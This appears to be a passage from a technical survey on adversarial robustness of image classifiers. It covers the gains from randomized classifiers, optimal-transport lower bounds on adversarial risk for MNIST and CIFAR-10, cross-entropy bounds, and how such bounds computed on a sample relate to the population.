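The triangle is also an odd cycle, but it is too short to be an odd hole, and randomizing helps there only because the joint conflict is missing. This difference matters for images, where a common budget limits the change in each pixel separately, so the reachable inputs form a box. If every two boxes in a collection overlap, their intervals along each coordinate also overlap in pairs. Those intervals must all share a number, because the largest lower end cannot exceed the smallest upper end. Choosing such a number for every coordinate gives an input common to all the boxes. Under this budget, examples that all conflict in pairs therefore also conflict jointly, which rules out the triangle's kind of advantage, and randomizing can help only when there is an odd hole or an odd antihole.

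Whether randomizing helps also depends on the masses. In the triangle at $\varepsilon=0.55$, it helps only if every corner has less than half of the mass, because a probabilistic classifier can protect either 1/2 of the mass or the whole mass of the heaviest corner, whichever is larger. With masses 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a constant classifier is optimal, with a risk of 0.4. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that one can check for the three structures in polynomial time. But they prove that deciding whether the difference in risk reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

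### How much randomizing can gain

The triangle generalizes to $K$ classes with one point each, placed at distance 1 from the origin along $K$ perpendicular axes. All pairs are $\sqrt2$ apart, so when $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt2$, every pair has a common reachable input but no three points do. The best deterministic classifier protects only one point and has a risk of $1-1/K$, while the best probabilistic classifier has a risk of 1/2. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use this example to show that the difference between the two risks approaches 1/2 as $K$ grows.

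With a larger budget, the attacker can merge larger groups. Any $k$ of the points have a common reachable input once $\varepsilon\ge\sqrt{(k-1)/k}$, and the best probabilistic classifier then protects each point with probability $1/k$ until the budget allows groups of $k+1$. For ten classes, the risks at some of these budgets are:

| Budget | Largest group | Best deterministic risk | Best probabilistic risk |
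|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.816 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.894 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.949 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

No example can do much better, because randomizing can at most halve the adversarial risk. Any probabilistic classifier can be turned into a deterministic one that answers with the label whose probability exceeds 1/2, if there is one. The deterministic classifier can err only on data points where the probabilistic one errs at least half the time under the worst attack. Its adversarial risk is therefore at most twice that of the probabilistic classifier, and the difference between the two risks is at most 1/2.

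The example with perpendicular axes has only one point per class and does not work when perturbations are limited in each coordinate. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore construct data from triangle-free graphs, using a method from graph theory that repeatedly links six copies of a graph. The share of points that a deterministic classifier can protect shrinks towards zero, while a probabilistic classifier can still protect every point half the time. The difference again approaches 1/2, but now with many points per class and also under a limit on each coordinate. However, these data sets are large and artificial, so they show that such a difference can occur without showing that it is typical.

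### Losses other than the count of errors

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extends the transport theory to losses that are convex in the classifier's probabilities. As with two classes, using cross-entropy with a fixed budget changes the objective but not the constraints on the $q_i$. In the triangle with equal masses, the lowest loss is $\log2\approx0.69$ at $\varepsilon=0.55$ and $\log3\approx1.10$ once all three balls meet.

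Comparing the optimal classifier with deterministic ones is no longer interesting under cross-entropy, because a deterministic classifier has infinite loss if the attacker can fool it on even one data point. The optimal classifier outputs intermediate probabilities but need not make random draws, since cross-entropy scores the probabilities themselves.

The paper also studies a family of losses that connects the two cases:

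$$\ell_\alpha(q)=-\frac{q^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-\alpha},\qquad \alpha\ge0,\ \alpha\ne1.$$

At $\alpha=0$ this loss is the probability of error, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes cross-entropy. Economists use the same functions to trade total welfare against fairness, and a larger $\alpha$ spreads protection more evenly. For the earlier pair of conflicting points with masses 0.7 and 0.3, the optimal classifier labels the heavier one correctly with probability 1, 0.84, 0.70 and 0.60 when $\alpha$ is 0, 1/2, 1 and 2. The loss from giving the correct label zero probability is infinite when $\alpha \ge 1$ but finite when $\alpha < 1$, so in the second case the classifier can rule out some labels entirely.

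Cross-entropy also changes the attacker's problem. The 0-1 loss required $\lambda$ to be at least as large as every perturbed class, but cross-entropy replaces this requirement with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best $\lambda$ is then the sum of the perturbed classes, and the attacker maximizes the conditional entropy of the label, which measures the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the perturbed input.

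Frank and Niles-Weed showed that with two classes, a single attack can be optimal for every loss they considered. This fails with three classes, and the six points on three rays are a counterexample. Under cross-entropy, the optimal classifier is right with probability 1/3 on each inner point and 2/3 on each outer point, for a loss of 0.75. To force this loss, the attacker must merge half of each inner point's mass with its outer neighbour and send the other half to the origin. The best classifier then errs on only 5/12 of the data. Merging neighbours completely raises this error to 1/2 but forces a cross-entropy of only 0.69, so no single attack is optimal for both cross-entropy and classification error.

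## Lower bounds on robust error measured on data

When the defender may use any classifier, the max-min value of the game is an error rate that no classifier can beat. One can compute this value for a finite data set. If 2,000 images contain 50 conflicting pairs, and no image belongs to two of them, then every classifier, including ensembles and randomized defences, errs under attack on an average of at least 50 images, or 2.5%.

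### Computing a two-class bound

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues computed this bound for pairs of image classes, with $k$ images from each class:

1. Choose a distance and a budget $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other.
3. Mark a pair as conflicting if its distance is at most $2\varepsilon$.
4. Find the largest number $M$ of conflicting pairs in which no image appears twice. The bound is $M/(2k)$.

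The last step used a standard routine for assignment problems, which pairs off all the images so that as many pairs as possible conflict. With 2,000 images per class, there are four million distances to compute.

Any matching gives a valid bound, not only the largest. A quick way to find one is to keep adding conflicting pairs that share no point with the pairs already chosen, until none are left. This finds at least $M/2$ pairs, because each added pair can block at most two pairs of the largest matching.

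The data came from CIFAR-10, MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing in the same format). Bhagoji and colleagues treated each image as a list of pixel values from 0 to 1 and measured the Euclidean distance between these lists. On MNIST, a Euclidean budget of 3 lets the attacker turn nine black pixels white. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a budget of 4 lets the attacker change every one by about 18/255.

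### The bounds beside trained networks

Bhagoji and colleagues used classes 3 and 7 from each data set: the digits 3 and 7, dresses and sneakers, and cats and horses. They compared the bounds with the errors of adversarially trained networks under a gradient attack. A stronger attack could only have widened the gap between the errors and the bounds. Without an attack, the networks were 99.9% accurate on digits and clothing and 97% accurate on cats and horses.

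The gap between the networks' robust error and the lower bound grew with the perturbation budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues suggested that at these budgets much of the perturbed data lies close to the decision boundary.

On CIFAR-10, however, Bhagoji and colleagues repeated the computation in 2021 with 5,000 training images per class and found that the bound stays at zero up to a budget of about 4. At a budget of 1.5, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training image would therefore make no errors on these images under attack, so the failure must come from the network or its training.

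The bound is even less informative when the budget limits the change in each pixel separately. In the 2019 paper, the bound for digits and clothing is almost always zero until the budget reaches 0.5, when the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. For cats and horses, it rises above zero only after 0.2, more than six times the common budget of 8/255. This is consistent with the Euclidean result, since changing each of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image a distance of only 1.74.

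At 8/255, the bound for cats and horses is zero, so all of a network's error on those images under attack is above the bound. This holds for the newest networks as well as those from 2019. Better training can reduce this error, but no network has reached the bound. Bhagoji and colleagues report similar results for other pairs of classes. If no two of the ten classes conflict at 8/255, the ten-class bound is also zero, whereas the best mixture in the 2023 comparison by Xie and colleagues still misclassified about half of the test images.

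Other researchers had derived lower bounds from the geometry of high-dimensional distributions, in which most points can lie close to any set of substantial mass. According to Bhagoji and colleagues, those bounds depend on the classifier's clean error and apply only when the adversary's budget exceeds a threshold. The matching bound can be positive even when some classifier makes no errors on clean data, as on MNIST.

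### The least cross-entropy

Networks are trained with cross-entropy, so the gap in the number of errors might only reflect the choice of surrogate loss. To test this, Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest possible adversarial cross-entropy on the same pairs of classes. This minimum is known as graph entropy and had already appeared in information theory as the solution to a coding problem.

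The algorithm starts from the guess that every point in a class has the same probability of being classified correctly, equal to that class's share of the mass. A maximum-flow computation then either proves the guess optimal or splits the data into two parts, and the algorithm repeats the procedure on each part.

In the earlier four-point example, the points $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ have masses 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and each conflicts with its neighbours. Each class has half the mass, so the first guess is 1/2 for every point. The flow computation shows that $a$ and $d$ should have higher probabilities and $b$ and $c$ lower ones. It also separates $a$ and $b$ from $c$ and $d$. Within each pair the probabilities are proportional to the masses, which gives 3/4 for $a$, 1/4 for $b$, 1/3 for $c$ and 2/3 for $d$. The probabilities of $b$ and $c$ sum to less than 1, so they satisfy the constraint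 from their conflict. The least cross-entropy is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for the first guess.

On the image data, the algorithm took tens of seconds and was up to 3,000 times faster than a general convex solver. On CIFAR-10, the general solver ran for more than 10,000 seconds at every budget above 5.6. In the worst case, the algorithm splits off one point at a time and needs a flow computation for each.

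Bhagoji and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks and measured their loss with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. On the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images, adversarial training came close to the minimum possible cross-entropy. The gap from the minimum was much larger for the number of errors, and on CIFAR-10 it was large for cross-entropy too.

They also tried replacing the labels with the optimal classifier's probabilities, while keeping the correct label's probability above a fixed minimum. These are the cross-entropy losses on Fashion-MNIST:

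| | $\varepsilon=4.6$, training | $\varepsilon=4.6$, test | $\varepsilon=5.0$, training | $\varepsilon=5.0$, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.349 | 0.348 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| Softened labels | 0.326 | 0.331 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Lower bound | 0.305 | – | 0.401 | – |

### What accounts for the gap

A network can exceed the bound because no setting of its weights does better, because training missed the best setting, or because it learned from too few examples. The losses on training images rule out the third explanation, since the bound applies to the same images. The surrogate loss cannot fully explain the gap either, because a gap remains when measured in cross-entropy.

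The softened labels help to separate the effect of training from the limits of the architecture. At a budget of 5.0, the loss of the network trained on ordinary labels exceeded the bound by 0.050. Softened labels removed 0.032 of this without a larger network, so nearly two thirds of the excess came from training. This assumes that AutoAttack came close to the worst perturbations in both cases. A much deeper network, ResNet-101, also reduced the loss to 0.42, but that result is harder to interpret because a larger network may be easier to train as well as more expressive. More than 15 other activation functions made no significant difference.

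Bhagoji and colleagues warn that a classifier that attains the bound on the training images may generalize badly. For example, the nearest-image rule makes no errors on the CIFAR-10 training images at any Euclidean budget below about 4, but it classifies new photographs poorly. A low bound therefore shows that some classifier is robust on the training images, but not that anyone could learn a useful one from them.

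### More classes and larger groups

The linear programme for several classes has one constraint for every group of images that the attacker can merge. Four classes of 50 images contain 15,000 pairs of images from different classes, 500,000 groups of three and 6.25 million groups of four. The attacker can merge a group only if it can merge every pair in the group. This condition rules out many of the larger groups when the attacker's budget is small, but few when it is large.

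Dai and colleagues reduce the cost by truncating the programme, which means keeping only the constraints for small groups. With fewer constraints, the defender seems able to achieve more than is really possible, so the result is still a valid lower bound but may be too low. There is also a ceiling on it. If no constraint involves more than $m$ images, the defender can set every probability of a correct answer to $1/m$, so the bound can never exceed $1-1/m$ for the 0-1 loss or $\log m$ for cross-entropy:

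| Largest group kept | Highest possible bound, 0-1 loss | Highest possible bound, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.30 |

In a ten-class problem, a lower bound computed from pairs alone therefore cannot exceed 0.50, even when the attacker can make all ten classes indistinguishable and force an error of 0.90.

Dai and colleagues also combine bounds for pairs of classes. One method uses the fact that a classifier for many classes cannot do better on classes $i$ and $j$ than the best two-class classifier. This gives $A_i+A_j\le a_{ij}$, where $A_i$ is the mass of class $i$ that the many-class classifier gets right under attack, and $a_{ij}$ is the most that any classifier can get right on the two classes together. In the earlier triangle with equal masses, every $a_{ij}$ is 1/3, so adding the three inequalities gives a total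 accuracy of at most 1/2. This method needs only a matching or a flow for each pair of classes, but its lower bound on error is never higher than that of the linear programme with all pairs.

An upper bound on the least error shows how much a truncated bound could be missing. Dai and colleagues obtain one by generalizing the Caro–Wei theorem from graph theory. The idea of the original theorem is to put the points in random order and protect each point that comes before all the points it conflicts with. No two protected points conflict, so some deterministic classifier protects them all. A point with $d_v$ conflicts comes first with probability $1/(d_v+1)$, and hence

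$$\text{least adversarial risk}\;\le\;1-\sum_v\frac{p_v}{d_v+1}.$$

For the triangle this gives 2/3, while the bound from pairs is 1/2. The true value is 1/2 when $\varepsilon=0.55$ and 2/3 when $\varepsilon=0.6$, so either bound can be exact. In the four-point example the upper bound is 0.55, well above the true value of 0.3.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* tests truncation on 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Allowing groups of three as well as pairs raised the bounds, but only slightly at small budgets. The bound rose smoothly with the budget under Euclidean distance, but it rose in steps when distance was measured by the largest difference in any pixel, because many pairs of images are almost equally far apart by that measure.

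For cross-entropy and large per-pixel budgets, the solver in that experiment did not converge within the allowed number of steps. One can then use a loss that is easier to compute with instead. The 0-1 loss and the losses $\ell_\alpha$ with $\alpha<1$ never exceed the cross-entropy, so their lower bounds also hold for cross-entropy, though they are weaker. If the attacker can merge four equally common classes completely, the bound is 0.75 with the 0-1 loss, 1.17 with $\alpha=0.75$ and 1.39 with cross-entropy. Starting the solver for a larger $\alpha$ from the solution for a smaller one also speeds up the computation considerably.

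The same paper also credits García Trillos, Jacobs, Kim and Werenski (2024) with exploring truncation in their work on algorithms based on multimarginal transport. It also cites another approach, M. Penka's genetic column generation (2025). Column generation in general starts with a few groups, solves the attacker's problem for those, and uses the dual solution to find another group that would improve the attack. Each intermediate solution is an attack the attacker could carry out, so stopping early still gives a valid bound. Because the groups can be any size, the ceiling of $1-1/m$ does not apply.

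### From the sample to the population

All these numbers describe a particular set of images. In high dimensions, two classes can overlap heavily even though no two sampled points come near each other. For example, suppose two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions have identity covariance and means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 1. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 1 can shift the two classes onto each other, so no classifier does better than guessing. But two points of opposite classes are typically about 14 apart, and in a sample of 1,000 points per class the closest such pair is roughly 10 apart, so the sample has no conflicts until the budget reaches about 5. At a budget of 1, the computed bound is zero, although the true value is 1/2.

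Bhagoji and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with Gaussian data, where the gap between the sample's bound and the population's grew with the dimension. On the image data, the bound rose as they included more images, although the fraction of pairs that conflict hardly changed. This is expected, because each image can conflict with more others in a larger sample. If one pair in 10,000 conflicts, an image has on average 0.01 conflicts among 100 images of the other class and 0.5 among 5,000.

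On average, the lower bound computed from a random sample is no higher than the lowest adversarial risk achievable on the population. This is because the best classifier for the population has, on average, the same adversarial risk on the sample as on the population, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample.

A positive bound consequently does carry over to the population, with a small allowance for chance. Changing one of $n$ examples changes the least error on the sample by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits the random variation of such quantities, then gives

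$$\text{population's least risk}\;\ge\;\text{sample bound}-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the examples are independent draws. With 5,000 images in each of two classes, the allowance is 0.012 at 95% confidence, so a sample bound of 0.10 implies that every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 0.088 on the population. This holds for a strict budget and in any dimension. A sample bound of zero, on the other hand, implies nothing about the population.

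In a 2019 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues work out how many examples a learner needs to find a robust classifier when the classes are Gaussian and their unknown mean comes from a known Gaussian prior. After $n$ examples, the learner has an estimate of the mean and faces an ordinary two-Gaussian game based on it. For a per-pixel budget $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, Schmidt and others had earlier shown that, in a setting with little noise, the number of examples needed lies between constant multiples of $\varepsilon^2d/\log d$ and $\varepsilon^2d$. Bhagoji and colleagues state that their formula for the least expected error closes this gap. The number of examples needed thus roughly quadruples when the budget doubles. The derivation leaves out the learner's remaining uncertainty about the mean, but the omission has little effect when the prior is narrow or $n$ is large.

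### Limit theorems for smooth attack costs

In September 2026, Kim and Kwon published a more complete statistical theory, but for an attacker who pays for each move instead of having a strict budget. The cost of moving $x$ to $x'$ must have the form $h(x-x')$, where $h$ is continuous, symmetric and strictly convex, grows faster than linearly, and meets a technical condition on its shape. Their main example is

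$$c(x,x')=\Big(\frac{d(x,x')}{\varepsilon}\Big)^p,\qquad p>1.$$

The cost function for a strict budget does not satisfy these conditions, but the smooth cost approaches it as $p$ grows, at every distance except exactly $\varepsilon$.

The value of the game with the smooth cost is still a lower bound on the value with a strict budget of $\varepsilon$. The attacker gains 1 from an error, and a move longer than $\varepsilon$ has a cost above 1, so the attacker never benefits from such a move. Shorter moves also have a cost in the smooth game, but they have none under the strict budget.

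Let $V_n$ be the value of the game on a sample of $n$ examples. Kim and Kwon's central limit theorem, mentioned in the previous section, has the form

$$\sqrt n\,\big(V_n-\mathbb{E}V_n\big)\;\to\;N\big(0,\mathrm{Var}(g)\big)$$

where the dual solution $g$ assigns a number to each labelled example, and the variance is over the data. Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, and the standard error of $V_n$ is at most about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 0.005 for 10,000 examples. The theorem requires $g$ to be exactly unique. In ordinary optimal transport with independent samples, it does no harm if one can add a constant to one part of the dual solution and subtract it from another. In the adversarial problem this would change the variance, because the number of examples in each class is random too.

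The theorem describes variation around the average sample value, which can be well below the population value. A second theorem describes variation around a population value, but for a modified game in which random noise blurs both the sample and the population. It requires the noise to have a sufficiently smooth density and the data not to have very heavy tails. Kim and Kwon compare the blurring to observing each image through unknown noise. If the noise is large, the value of the blurred game may differ considerably from that of the original.

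They also prove that, as the sample grows, some subsequence of the optimal classifiers and attacks converges to an equilibrium for the population. Convergence can fail with a strict budget, as in their example of three classes whose balls meet at a single point.

With a strict budget, the value computed from a growing sample converges to the population's value at all but countably many budgets. In a large sample, one can match almost all of its mass to population mass within a small distance $\eta$. An attacker on the sample with budget $\varepsilon$ can then copy nearly everything that an attacker on the population can do with budget $\varepsilon-\eta$. The sample value can therefore stay too low only if the population value jumps at $\varepsilon$, and a value that never decreases with the budget has at most countably many jumps. Kim and Kwon's example is an exception because the value jumps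 at exactly the budget they chose. The convergence argument gives neither a rate nor a normal approximation.

For smooth costs, Kim and Kwon show that the adversarial risk on the population of the classifier that is optimal for the sample exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times the 1-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population. This is the least average distance that mass must move to turn one into the other, where changing a label counts as a distance of 1. If the data have a finite third moment, the expected 1-Wasserstein distance shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$ in one dimension, with an extra logarithmic factor in two, and as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d\ge3$ dimensions. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, halving the resulting bound would take $2^{784}$ times as many images. The bound improves if the data are bounded and lie close to a set of lower dimension, because that dimension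 then replaces $d$. With an effective dimension of about 20, halving the bound would still take about a million times as many images.
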